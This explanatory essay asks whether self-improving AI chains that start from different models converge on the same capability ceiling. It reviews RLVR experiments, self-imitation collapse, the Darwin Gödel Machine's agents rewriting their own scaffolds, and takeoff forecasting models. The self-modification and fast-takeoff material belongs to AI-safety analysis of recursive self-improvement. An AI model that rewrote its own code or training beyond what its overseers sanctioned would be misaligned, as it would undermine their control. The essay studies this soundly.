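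His argument from the many dimensions of the space of possible minds is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a design consists of 20 on/off choices, and the capability of each combination is random. A design is a local optimum if it is better than all 20 designs that differ from it by one choice, which has a probability of 1 in 21. Most designs can therefore be improved by changing one choice. But there are about a million designs, so about 50,000 of them are local optima, and only one of those is the best. With more choices, any particular design is less likely to be a local optimum, but the total number of local optima grows. Similar designs usually perform similarly, so there should be fewer local optima in practice than in this example, but having many dimensions doesn't by itself reduce their number.

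To leap to a distant design, a chain has to predict how well that design will perform, but most of the chain's evidence comes from designs close to its own. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI's behaviour may be computationally irreducible, meaning there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it. The chain would then have to build each distant design to learn whether it was any good. If each one required a new chip factory, even a very capable chain could try only a few.

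## Reading experiments in which different starting models were improved

A fair test of the convergence assumption would improve several different starting models by the same method, with equal resources, until none of them gained any more. It would also repeat the process several times from each one, as Travisano's team did with bacteria, to separate the effect of the starting model from luck. The assumption would gain support if the models' scores ended much closer together than they began, on a benchmark that none of them had nearly solved. Each existing experiment on AI systems meets only some of these conditions.

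### Different models, same training

In 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company, trained a program called AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go by having it play itself, starting from random moves. Another DeepMind program, AlphaGo Master, used almost the same learning method but began by imitating human experts. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of the 100 games between them.

Starting without any knowledge of human play therefore did no lasting harm, and may even have helped. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the starting point, because AlphaGo Master also relied on some hand-written knowledge of Go. Go also suits self-improvement unusually well, because the rules always determine who has won.

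Most of the newer experiments apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to language models. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested the same RLVR training on two small models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The models were trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

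Even before training, Qwen sometimes checked its intermediate results and abandoned approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. Qwen's scores rose as these habits became more common. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does in some successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of examples, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed the habits. After they repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. The examples worked equally well when their solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the right habits. Llama reached only 30 to 35 percent when the examples omitted the reasoning or replaced it with filler of the same length. Qwen stopped exploring the useful habits after training on examples without reasoning,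 so a small change to the starting system could also be harmful.

This experiment trained two different models with the same method for the same number of steps. Their initial scores were similar, but their final scores were far apart. However, 250 steps is a short run, and Llama might have developed the habits later. The gap was also easy to close, although the help came from another company's model. The result is therefore evidence against convergence for isolated chains trained with this method, but much weaker evidence against convergence for chains that can learn from each other.

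### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

If RLVR strengthens only what a model can already do, the starting model sets a ceiling for everything that follows. To look for such a ceiling, researchers compare how many problems a model can solve with one attempt and with many. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

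1 − (1 − p)^k

For a problem with p = 1 percent, this is 1 percent for a single attempt and about 92 percent for 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, training raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

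Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so the researchers read some of the solutions. They checked 25 of the hardest problems that one original model had solved on a test of school mathematics, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The choice of training algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, and the trained models' first-attempt scores were all about 43 percentage points below the original model's score with 256 attempts.

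Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why such training has trouble with the hardest problems. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the weight that training gives to an attempt is

(r − average r) / (spread of r + a small constant)

where r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and the average and spread are those of all the attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 0.8 percent. If it gets 512, the chance is 40 percent.

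Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so the ceiling is not absolute. The starting model still limits which answers training is likely to find in a realistic number of attempts.

### Longer training and more attempts

One reply to Yue's team was that researchers had stopped training too early. In 2025 a team at the chip company Nvidia developed ProRL, a method for continuing RLVR for thousands of steps, and argued that it expands what a model can solve.

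Wu and colleagues, who include some of ProRL's developers, compared the second version of the ProRL model with its starting model on 3,404 questions, with at least 1,024 attempts per question. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Most of the new successes were outside mathematics.

Results varied by task. On one hard graph-colouring task, prolonged training raised the first-attempt score from 12 to 96 percent, but the starting model also reached 100 percent when it had 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model scored 28 percent on the first attempt, compared with 4 percent for the starting model, but after 1,024 attempts it scored 30 percent, compared with 40. On a few other tasks, the ProRL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts. Long training can therefore help a model solve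 new problems, as ProRL's supporters claim, but in this comparison the losses were more than three times as large as the gains.

A levelling-off may also come from the training method. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, took a ProRL model that had almost stopped improving after 3,000 steps and continued its training in two ways. One copy still got 16 attempts at each problem, while the other got 512. Both used the same hardware:

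| Training after step 3,000 | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The copy trained with 512 attempts was ahead on all three tests after fewer hours, and it was still improving when the experiment ended. Someone who saw only the training with 16 attempts could have mistaken its plateau for the model's final level. The differences are small, though, and neither method produced consistent gains on some individual benchmarks.

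Wu and colleagues found a larger effect of training method in a separate experiment. They trained one model on one dataset in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of example answers. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning version solved 40.8 percent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 36.0 percent for the imitation version. With 256 attempts, the imitation version solved 66.9 percent, the untrained model 63.2 percent, and the reinforcement learning version 55.2 percent.

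Training on the output of a stronger model, or teacher, can raise the ceiling further. Yue's team found that a Qwen model trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts they tested.

Cai and colleagues needed far fewer examples. They worked with five starting models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, and repeated the following steps three times:

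1. Give the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which ones it can rarely or never solve.
2. Train it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of its ability.
3. Use ordinary RLVR on a suitable range of problems to make the new skills reliable.

Using a few dozen well-chosen examples raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by an average of 0.5 points. The apparent limit on performance could therefore be raised with very few examples.

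This experiment is a promising test of convergence because it started with five different models, but the average gain of 9.8 points doesn't show whether they ended closer together. If every model gained exactly that much, the gaps between them would stay the same. The shared teacher also complicates the result, because it alone may make the models more alike.

### What happens without an outside signal

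A chain without a teacher or a program that checks its answers has to rely on its own output and judgement. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, calculate what happens if each model simply learns to imitate the one before. If a model produces outputs with distribution Q and its successor has distribution R, the successor's average error in training is

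H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the uncertainty in the first model's outputs, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q, and is zero only if the two are identical. The best successor by this measure is therefore an exact copy of the first model, so capability doesn't change along a chain of perfect imitators.

Real training uses a limited number of samples, which makes things worse. Suppose each model learns only from 1,000 samples of its predecessor's output and reproduces their frequencies exactly. On average, the chance that two random outputs differ falls by a thousandth in each generation. After 1,000 generations it is about 37 percent of its original value, and eventually only one output remains. Which one remains depends partly on chance, so even two identical models could end up with different outputs.

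Outside data changes this result. Zenil and colleagues consider a chain in which each new distribution is a mixture of a fixed outside distribution P and the previous model's distribution:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Here αₜ is the share of outside data in generation t. Each generation multiplies the difference between Qₜ and P by 1 − αₜ. The difference approaches zero if the shares add up to infinity, even if each share is smaller than the one before.

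For example, suppose 80 percent of the answers to a question in the outside data are correct, while two models start at 20 and 60 percent. If outside data supplies 1/2 of the first mixture, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on, both chains approach 80 percent. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of each model's initial gap from 80 percent remains, and the chains approach 50 and 70 percent. The share of outside data falls towards zero in both cases, but the starting model has a lasting effect only in the second.

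This gives an exact condition for convergence, but only for chains that imitate the same outside data. Chains with different data would approach different distributions, and a chain that only imitates its data can't surpass it. To do better, a chain needs some way to identify good new answers. The rules of Go provided this for AlphaGo Zero, which generated all its own games but could not change what counted as a win.

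Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the ways AI systems check their own work by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its answers at the bottom. They found that self-improvement has been strongest where the checks are most reliable. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and may make it worse. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adds that models usually stop gaining from revising their own text within a few rounds, and that they often fail to fix an error even after being shown where it is.

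Chen and colleagues also describe a study of literary translation with nine language models. Revision improved mainly fluency, style and terminology, and moved the text towards what the revising model would have written itself. Two models that revised the same draft by their own judgement could therefore settle on different texts without either correcting the draft's mistakes. This fits the equations of Sun's team, in which a model's final level depends on how well it can judge its own answers at the start.

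Convergence is most plausible in fields such as formal mathematics, where every chain can use the same reliable check, and less plausible where each chain may have to rely on standards it inherited from its starting model.

### Changing the code around a fixed model

A chain can also improve without further training. An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and tests. The agent can rewrite its scaffold while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

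In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that does this. It began with one simple coding agent, built on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the system worked like this:

1. It chose an agent from an archive of earlier ones, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studied records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code.
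3. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the best score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents' improvements included better editing tools and ways of reviewing their own work.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without the archive, in which each agent could build only on the most recent one. This version did significantly worse on both benchmarks. The full system could return to a mediocre agent and develop it in a new direction, which is one way to escape the local optima described earlier. A second version kept the archive but always used the original agent to make the modifications. It also did worse, so the agents' improved ability to change code seems to have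 helped produce later gains.

The experiment shows that a chain's search method can have a large effect on how capable it becomes. It can't show whether different starts lead to the same level, because every run began with the same agent. The features the system discovered also helped agents built on other models, which suggests that chains could copy useful scaffolds from each other even if their models differ.

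Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that frozen weights set a ceiling for such a system. If V*(W) is the highest quality that weights W can reach with any scaffold the model can build, the argument is short:

1. The quality of the system's work can never exceed V*(W).
2. All its future gains together can therefore be no larger than the distance from its current quality to V*(W).
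3. If every round brings some gain, the gains must shrink towards zero.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from step 1, but step 1 is an assumption. It is plausible for a scaffold that only rearranges prompts, since no prompt gives a weak model unlimited ability. It is less clear for a scaffold that can run programs. Those programs could include a chess engine that plays far better than the model, or code that trains a new model and gives it the work. The original weights would still be frozen, but they would no longer limit the system in the same way.

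Even if step 1 is true, V*(W) is only an upper bound, and agents with different models could have different bounds.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models gain more from the same process. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a stronger Claude Sonnet, four rounds to solve each of 55 programming tasks. They scored each round by the largest share of a task's tests that the model had passed so far. After the first round, Haiku's average score rose by 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033 over the next three rounds, about 0.17 in total. Sonnet's rose by 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029, about 0.25 in total, so the gap between them widened.

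The pattern may be similar when a model designs the improvement process itself. The same paper cites work by Xue and Yang in which this approach did better than fixed procedures with a strong model but worse with a medium-strength one. If this continued over many generations, a small initial lead could grow.

Four rounds are too few to establish final levels, though, and the shrinking gains have other possible causes. Work on a task stopped as soon as a solution passed, so the tasks left for later rounds were fewer and harder. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also found that in 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, the amount of code that changed typically fell to about 77 percent of the previous amount with each saved version. It also fell, to about 86 percent, in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools. People usually make large changes first and small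 corrections later, so a slowdown of this kind doesn't show that a system is near a ceiling.

### Why similar models are weak evidence

The leading companies' models often get similar scores and make similar mistakes. This could be because they are converging towards a natural limit, but it could also be because their developers use the same data, copy each other's outputs or adopt the same methods.

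In the Countdown experiment, Llama reached Qwen's level after learning reasoning habits from a third company's model. DeepSeek similarly influenced Qwen, and Cai's team used the same training recipe for models from three families.

Models with equal scores may also have different abilities. In one of Wu's comparisons, a model solved 12 questions in a section of the LiveBench benchmark before RLVR and 12 after it, but only 10 of the questions were the same. To judge whether two models are alike, a forecaster should compare their answers question by question.

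Shared mistakes are more informative than shared successes, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If two models each get 80 percent of questions right and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 percent. A much larger overlap means their errors are related, but that may only be because some questions are hard for all models.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how much failures overlapped among 30 agents, all based on Haiku or Sonnet. The average agent failed about 36 percent of the 55 tasks. If failures were independent, the chance that all 30 would fail a given task would be about 3 in 100 trillion. Yet every round included at least one task that all 30 failed, and on 23 of the tasks, at least half of the agents failed. The agents came from one company and differed mainly in their instructions and random choices, so common origins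 could explain much of the overlap, and very hard tasks could explain some of it. Neither explanation requires the models to be near a limit.

Overlapping errors also limit what agents can achieve by voting. Suppose three agents face three tasks and each fails a different one. A majority vote gets all three tasks right, although each agent alone gets only two. If they all fail the same task, voting doesn't help. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the same lack of variety to bring diminishing returns when companies add thousands of research agents.

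Similarity between the chains would be better evidence if they had developed separately. AlphaGo Zero, for example, never saw a human game, yet it rediscovered standard opening sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later came to prefer its own variations. This suggests that very different learners can acquire some of the same knowledge from a game with fixed rules. Language models rarely provide such a clean case, because nearly all of them learn from large collections of human text.

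Language models also don't all seem to be approaching one ideal way of predicting. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language model versions from five families on sequences of digits that short programs had generated. They compared each model with a simple method that predicts from how often each digit has appeared so far. A Solomonoff-style predictor that gives this method a weight of one tenth can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. The models were fairly small and the task was artificial, so the result is weak evidence about the most capable systems. But it shows how far apart models can be on a task that ordinary benchmarks don't cover.

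### What no experiment has tested

None of these studies follows several different chains through many generations in which the AI systems change their own training methods, weights and scaffolds. The RLVR experiments change the weights using a fixed method that people designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the scaffold but keeps the weights fixed, and people designed its rules for choosing agents. Zhang and colleagues leave the training of new models to future work because of its cost. In their survey, Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the research concerns improvement against a fixed outside standard, and that closed loops without human review are rare.

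AI companies may have come closer to testing this, but outsiders see only what the companies publish. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is good evidence about how quickly AI speeds up research at that company, but it doesn't address whether self-improving systems that start differently would reach the same level of capability. The companies' own models aren't a controlled comparison, since each generation also benefits from more computation, new data and ideas from elsewhere.

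Researchers could afford a useful first experiment by using small models. They could take five models trained on separate data, let each improve its own training and scaffold, and run three copies of each. All fifteen runs would have the same computing budget and outside checks, and none could see another's outputs. They would then test whether the gaps between the five groups shrank over successive generations. Once the runs levelled off, the researchers could increase the number of attempts, as in *BroRL*, to find out whether the method had caused the plateau.

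Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose another missing experiment but haven't run it. It would keep one model frozen and give it increasingly powerful scaffolds, from no tools at all to the ability to write tools and keep them for later rounds. The model would attempt the same tasks for the same number of rounds with every scaffold, and would continue even after a success. If better scaffolds only helped it solve the same tasks sooner, it would be more credible that the weights set a ceiling. If they kept allowing it to solve new tasks, the ceiling would have to be higher than the early plateaus suggest. Repeating the experiment with models from different companies would show whether their plateaus move closer together as the scaffolds improve.

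## Putting the answer into a forecast

Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question, but anyone who models recursive self-improvement still has to decide where growth ends. In terms of effective compute, a developer's final level is the computing power it can obtain, C, multiplied by the greatest efficiency its software can reach, e. Forecasters can treat these two quantities in three ways:

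| Form of the model | Final level of developer i | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One ceiling for all | U | Every developer can find the best methods and has enough hardware to use them |
| A ceiling set by resources | e × Cᵢ | Methods spread between developers, but chips and energy do not |
| A ceiling that also depends on the starting system | eᵢ × Cᵢ | Developers keep methods and data secret, or cannot use what others have found |

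Suppose one developer has four times as much computing power as another. If all systems have the same ceiling, both developers end at the same level of capability. If the ceiling depends only on resources, the first developer ends four times as high as the second. If it also depends on the starting system, and the first developer's software can become twice as efficient as the second's, the first ends eight times as high.

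A single ceiling is the easiest to use because it requires no facts about particular developers. It suits narrow tasks, such as transcribing clear speech, where every developer has enough resources to reach the maximum. For general capability, a ceiling set by resources is a better default. AI companies hire each other's researchers and study each other's products, so methods spread more easily than chip factories do. But using this ceiling still means assuming that whatever the leader discovers eventually reaches everyone. Letting the ceiling depend on the starting system avoids that assumption but requires a quantity, eᵢ, that nobody can yet measure.

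A forecaster who can't decide whether developers' software limits are equal can assign a probability to each case. For example, the forecaster might assign a 70 percent chance that two developers' limits are equal and a 30 percent chance that one is ten times the other. With equal hardware, the forecast then includes a 30 percent chance of a permanent tenfold gap. In a model with the same ceiling for all developers, that chance is zero.

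### What current models assume

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model for Forethought has one figure for how far software can improve. They are unsure of this figure, so they run the model many times with different values. The model is still not suitable for comparing developers, because every developer in a given run has the same limit, whether that is 9 orders of magnitude away or 15.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a three-stage model by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters. AI first learns to do all of a developer's coding, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The last stage ends with AI "asymptoting at the limits of intelligence", but the forecasters don't argue that every developer would reach the same limits.

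The model's results give some reason for doubt. In some runs, the explosion fizzles out, and AI becomes superintelligent only after the developer gets more computing power. Resources limit capability in those runs, at least temporarily. Lifland also points out that the model assumes progress in data will keep pace with progress in algorithms. If it doesn't, developers with different data could stall at different levels.

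*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies how progress in one field of research raises productivity in others, and how higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. Infinite growth has no final level, so this simulation can't support a claim about where different chains end. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes such infinities literally. Modellers generally expect the equations to stop fitting reality before then.

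None of these models needs the convergence assumption for its main purpose, which is to estimate how soon and how fast AI will advance. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which revises the AI Futures forecast, defines full automation of coding as the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. A forecaster can estimate that date without knowing what level of capability the second company will eventually reach. Someone who applies the end point of a one-developer model to every developer, however, is assuming convergence.

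### Two developers three months apart

Suppose two developers follow the same law. Effective compute grows tenfold a year up to level 10, a thousandfold a year from there to level 1,000,000, and then stops. Tenfold is roughly the current rate, according to Genewein and colleagues, and a thousandfold represents a period when AI does most of the research. The leader is at level 1 in month 0, and the follower reaches each level three months later:

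| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 10 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 56 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 24 | 10,000 | 1,800 | 5.6 |
| 32 | 1,000,000 | 180,000 | 5.6 |
| 35 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The follower is always three months behind the leader, but the ratio between their levels depends on the growth rate. At tenfold annual growth, three months multiplies the level by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, and at thousandfold growth by 1,000^(1/4), or about 5.6. The follower does exactly what the leader did three months earlier, but someone who watched only the ratio might conclude in month 15 that it was failing and in month 35 that it had made a remarkable recovery.

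The differences in capability are smaller than these ratios may suggest. If a thousandfold increase in effective compute still produces an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a ratio of 5.6 produces a quarter of that improvement and a ratio of 1.8 produces a twelfth.

If the follower's ceiling is lowered to 100,000 and nothing else changes, the follower stops in month 31. The leader reaches 1,000,000 a month later and stays at ten times the follower's level. Until month 31, both developers have the same levels as they did with the higher ceiling. A forecaster therefore could not tell from more than two and a half years of perfect measurements whether the gap would close.

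The same three-month lead matters far more when growth is faster. Forethought finds it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. It estimates that better software could raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude. At one doubling a day, the leader would reach that ceiling in 40 days, about seven weeks before the follower began its own rapid growth.

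### Whether a shared ceiling matters in time

Many forecasts end before any physical ceiling matters. Forethought estimates that software, chips and energy on Earth leave room for 23 orders of magnitude of growth, which would last 23 years at tenfold growth a year and less than eight years at a thousandfold. A forecast to 2035 that assumes the current rate therefore hardly depends on where the physical ceiling is, though a shortage of data or a flaw in the starting system could stop a chain much sooner.

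Ord describes how growth might unfold before then:

- Phase 0: human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
- Phase 1: AI does more of the research, so each round of improvement takes less time and growth accelerates.
- Phase 2: the rounds can't get any shorter, and growth continues at a much faster exponential rate.
- Phase 3: the gains shrink as capability approaches its ceiling.

He calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. His example comes from Ray Solomonoff, who imagined computers that do the research needed to double their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, after which speed is infinite.

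Suppose instead that no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and each later one takes a month. After four years, the computers are only 64 times as fast as at the start. They are then doubling every month, or about 4,000-fold a year, but a rise of 12 orders of magnitude takes nearly seven years from the start.

A minimum generation time also limits how far ahead a leader can get. In Solomonoff's original example, a follower three months behind has reached 16 times the starting speed when the leader's speed becomes infinite. With the one-month minimum, the leader's advantage grows to three doublings, or a factor of 8, and stays there until the leader slows down.

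Ord thinks it very likely that rounds of self-improvement have a minimum length. An AI can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The shortest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so they soon stop yielding much. Forethought estimated in 2025 that training a leading model takes about three months. If that were the minimum for everyone, a developer three months behind would be one generation behind.

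The minimum doubling time may differ between developers, though. If one can double its capability every month and another only every two months, the ratio of their capabilities grows 64-fold each year. A common ceiling would eventually close even this gap, unless the leader acted to stop the other from catching up.

Even if RSI only made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the human pace. The leader could use that time to buy most of the new chips or sign long contracts for electricity. If it ended up with nine times as much hardware as the follower, the two would have different ceilings even if their software eventually became equally good. A model with a single ceiling for all systems would then predict the wrong outcome, despite being right that the software would converge.

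Regulation could give the follower time, depending on how the rules work. Ord lists an enforced pause at certain levels of capability as one option. If every developer had to pause for three months on reaching a given level, the lag would stay the same, because the follower would have to pause too. But the follower could use the pause to catch up if it ended for everyone on the same date.

The developers might also be equally capable for a while before they reach their final levels. In Forethought's scenario of a software explosion that slows early, a follower with equal hardware could catch up on software during the slowdown. But later growth would depend on more chips, and new chip factories take years to build, so the developer that started building them earlier could then pull ahead again. A forecast could reasonably assume a common ceiling if it ends during the slowdown, but not if it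 extends further.

Distant resources matter only for very long forecasts. The nearest star to the sun is just over four light years away, so a spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need more than 40 years to reach it. Resources that grow with the cube of time double whenever the elapsed time grows by 26 percent, so after 1,000 years of expansion, the next doubling would take another 260 years. A government planning for the 2030s can therefore ignore the possibility that two chains might eventually have access to equal shares of the galaxy.

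### Where real chains stood in 2026

The most detailed public figures on AI-driven research come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI.

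Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, speeding up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Choosing what to work on has been harder for AI. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, since the test only included moments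 when they had chosen badly.

The length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete on their own has also been growing faster. According to Anthropic, it used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours. Anthropic concludes that AI is already speeding up AI development but can't yet design and build its own successor without people.

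These figures fit the beginning of Ord's phase 1, in which growth accelerates, but they don't show where that growth will end. Anthropic considers a future in which its exponential trends turn out to be S-curves that flatten, but thinks this unlikely and writes, "We have not yet seen that curve bend." The lack of a bend is evidence against a ceiling close to current levels but not against a higher one, because an S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential. A trend can also bend without capability reaching a ceiling. Claude's share of new code, for example, can't exceed 100 percent, so it must flatten soon even if Claude keeps improving.

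Evidence about one company also can't show whether different companies are heading for the same level of capability. Forecasters need to compare developers to learn that, for example by measuring how many months open-weight models, which anyone can download, are behind the best publicly available closed models.

Even an exact figure for this lag would not reveal a ceiling. In the worked example, a steady three-month lag is consistent with either a shared ceiling or a permanent tenfold gap. It would also be consistent with endless growth. Developers of open-weight models can learn from the leaders' products and published methods, so a short lag may show how quickly ideas spread rather than where an isolated chain would stop. The comparison also leaves out the leading companies' unreleased models, so the true lag may be longer.

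The gap between two systems can grow even if the lag between them stays the same. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a three-month lag means the leader has 1.8 times as much as the follower. If effective compute starts doubling twice as fast, it grows a hundredfold a year, and the same lag means the leader has 3.2 times as much.

Ideas may also spread less easily in future, because companies may keep more of their methods secret as those methods become more valuable. That would make it more plausible that the highest capability a self-improving system can reach depends on the system it started from.

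### Observations that should change a forecast

The most useful evidence for the convergence assumption would be separate chains that levelled off at about the same score, on a measure with no maximum. The more separate the chains were, the more this result should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the assumption a 30 percent chance and thinks that, if it were true, two chains would level off close together 80 percent of the time. If the chains developed in isolation and would level off close together only 20 percent of the time if the assumption were false, seeing them do so should raise the forecaster's estimate to 63 percent. If they copied each other throughout and would level off close together 70 percent of the time even if the assumption were false, the estimate should rise only to 33 percent.

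Several other observations would help a forecaster choose between the three forms:

- A chain levels off, gets more chips and starts improving again. This favours a ceiling set by resources.
- A chain levels off and starts improving again after copying a method or dataset from a rival, with no new hardware. Its earlier limit then depended on its own history. The case for a common ceiling becomes weaker for chains that keep secrets and stronger for those that share.
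- A newly designed system overtakes an old chain that had stopped improving at the same level. This is the test suggested by the growth equations, and it would show that the old chain had exhausted its own design.
- The follower takes longer and longer to reach levels that the leader has already passed. This counts against a common ceiling only if the follower's gains are also shrinking towards zero. A follower that is merely slower will still arrive.
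- Chains with different designs and data all stop at the same level, and more attempts, better tests and new hardware don't help any of them. This would be strong evidence for a common ceiling, especially if the level matched a limit that someone had calculated beforehand.

Forecasters also need to know how long each round of improvement takes to interpret a slowdown. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If progress slows because the rounds are getting longer, for example while a company waits for chips, the chain may still be far below its final level. If the rounds take as long as before but each one yields less improvement, a ceiling is more likely, and the developer can test whether it comes from the hardware, the data or the design.
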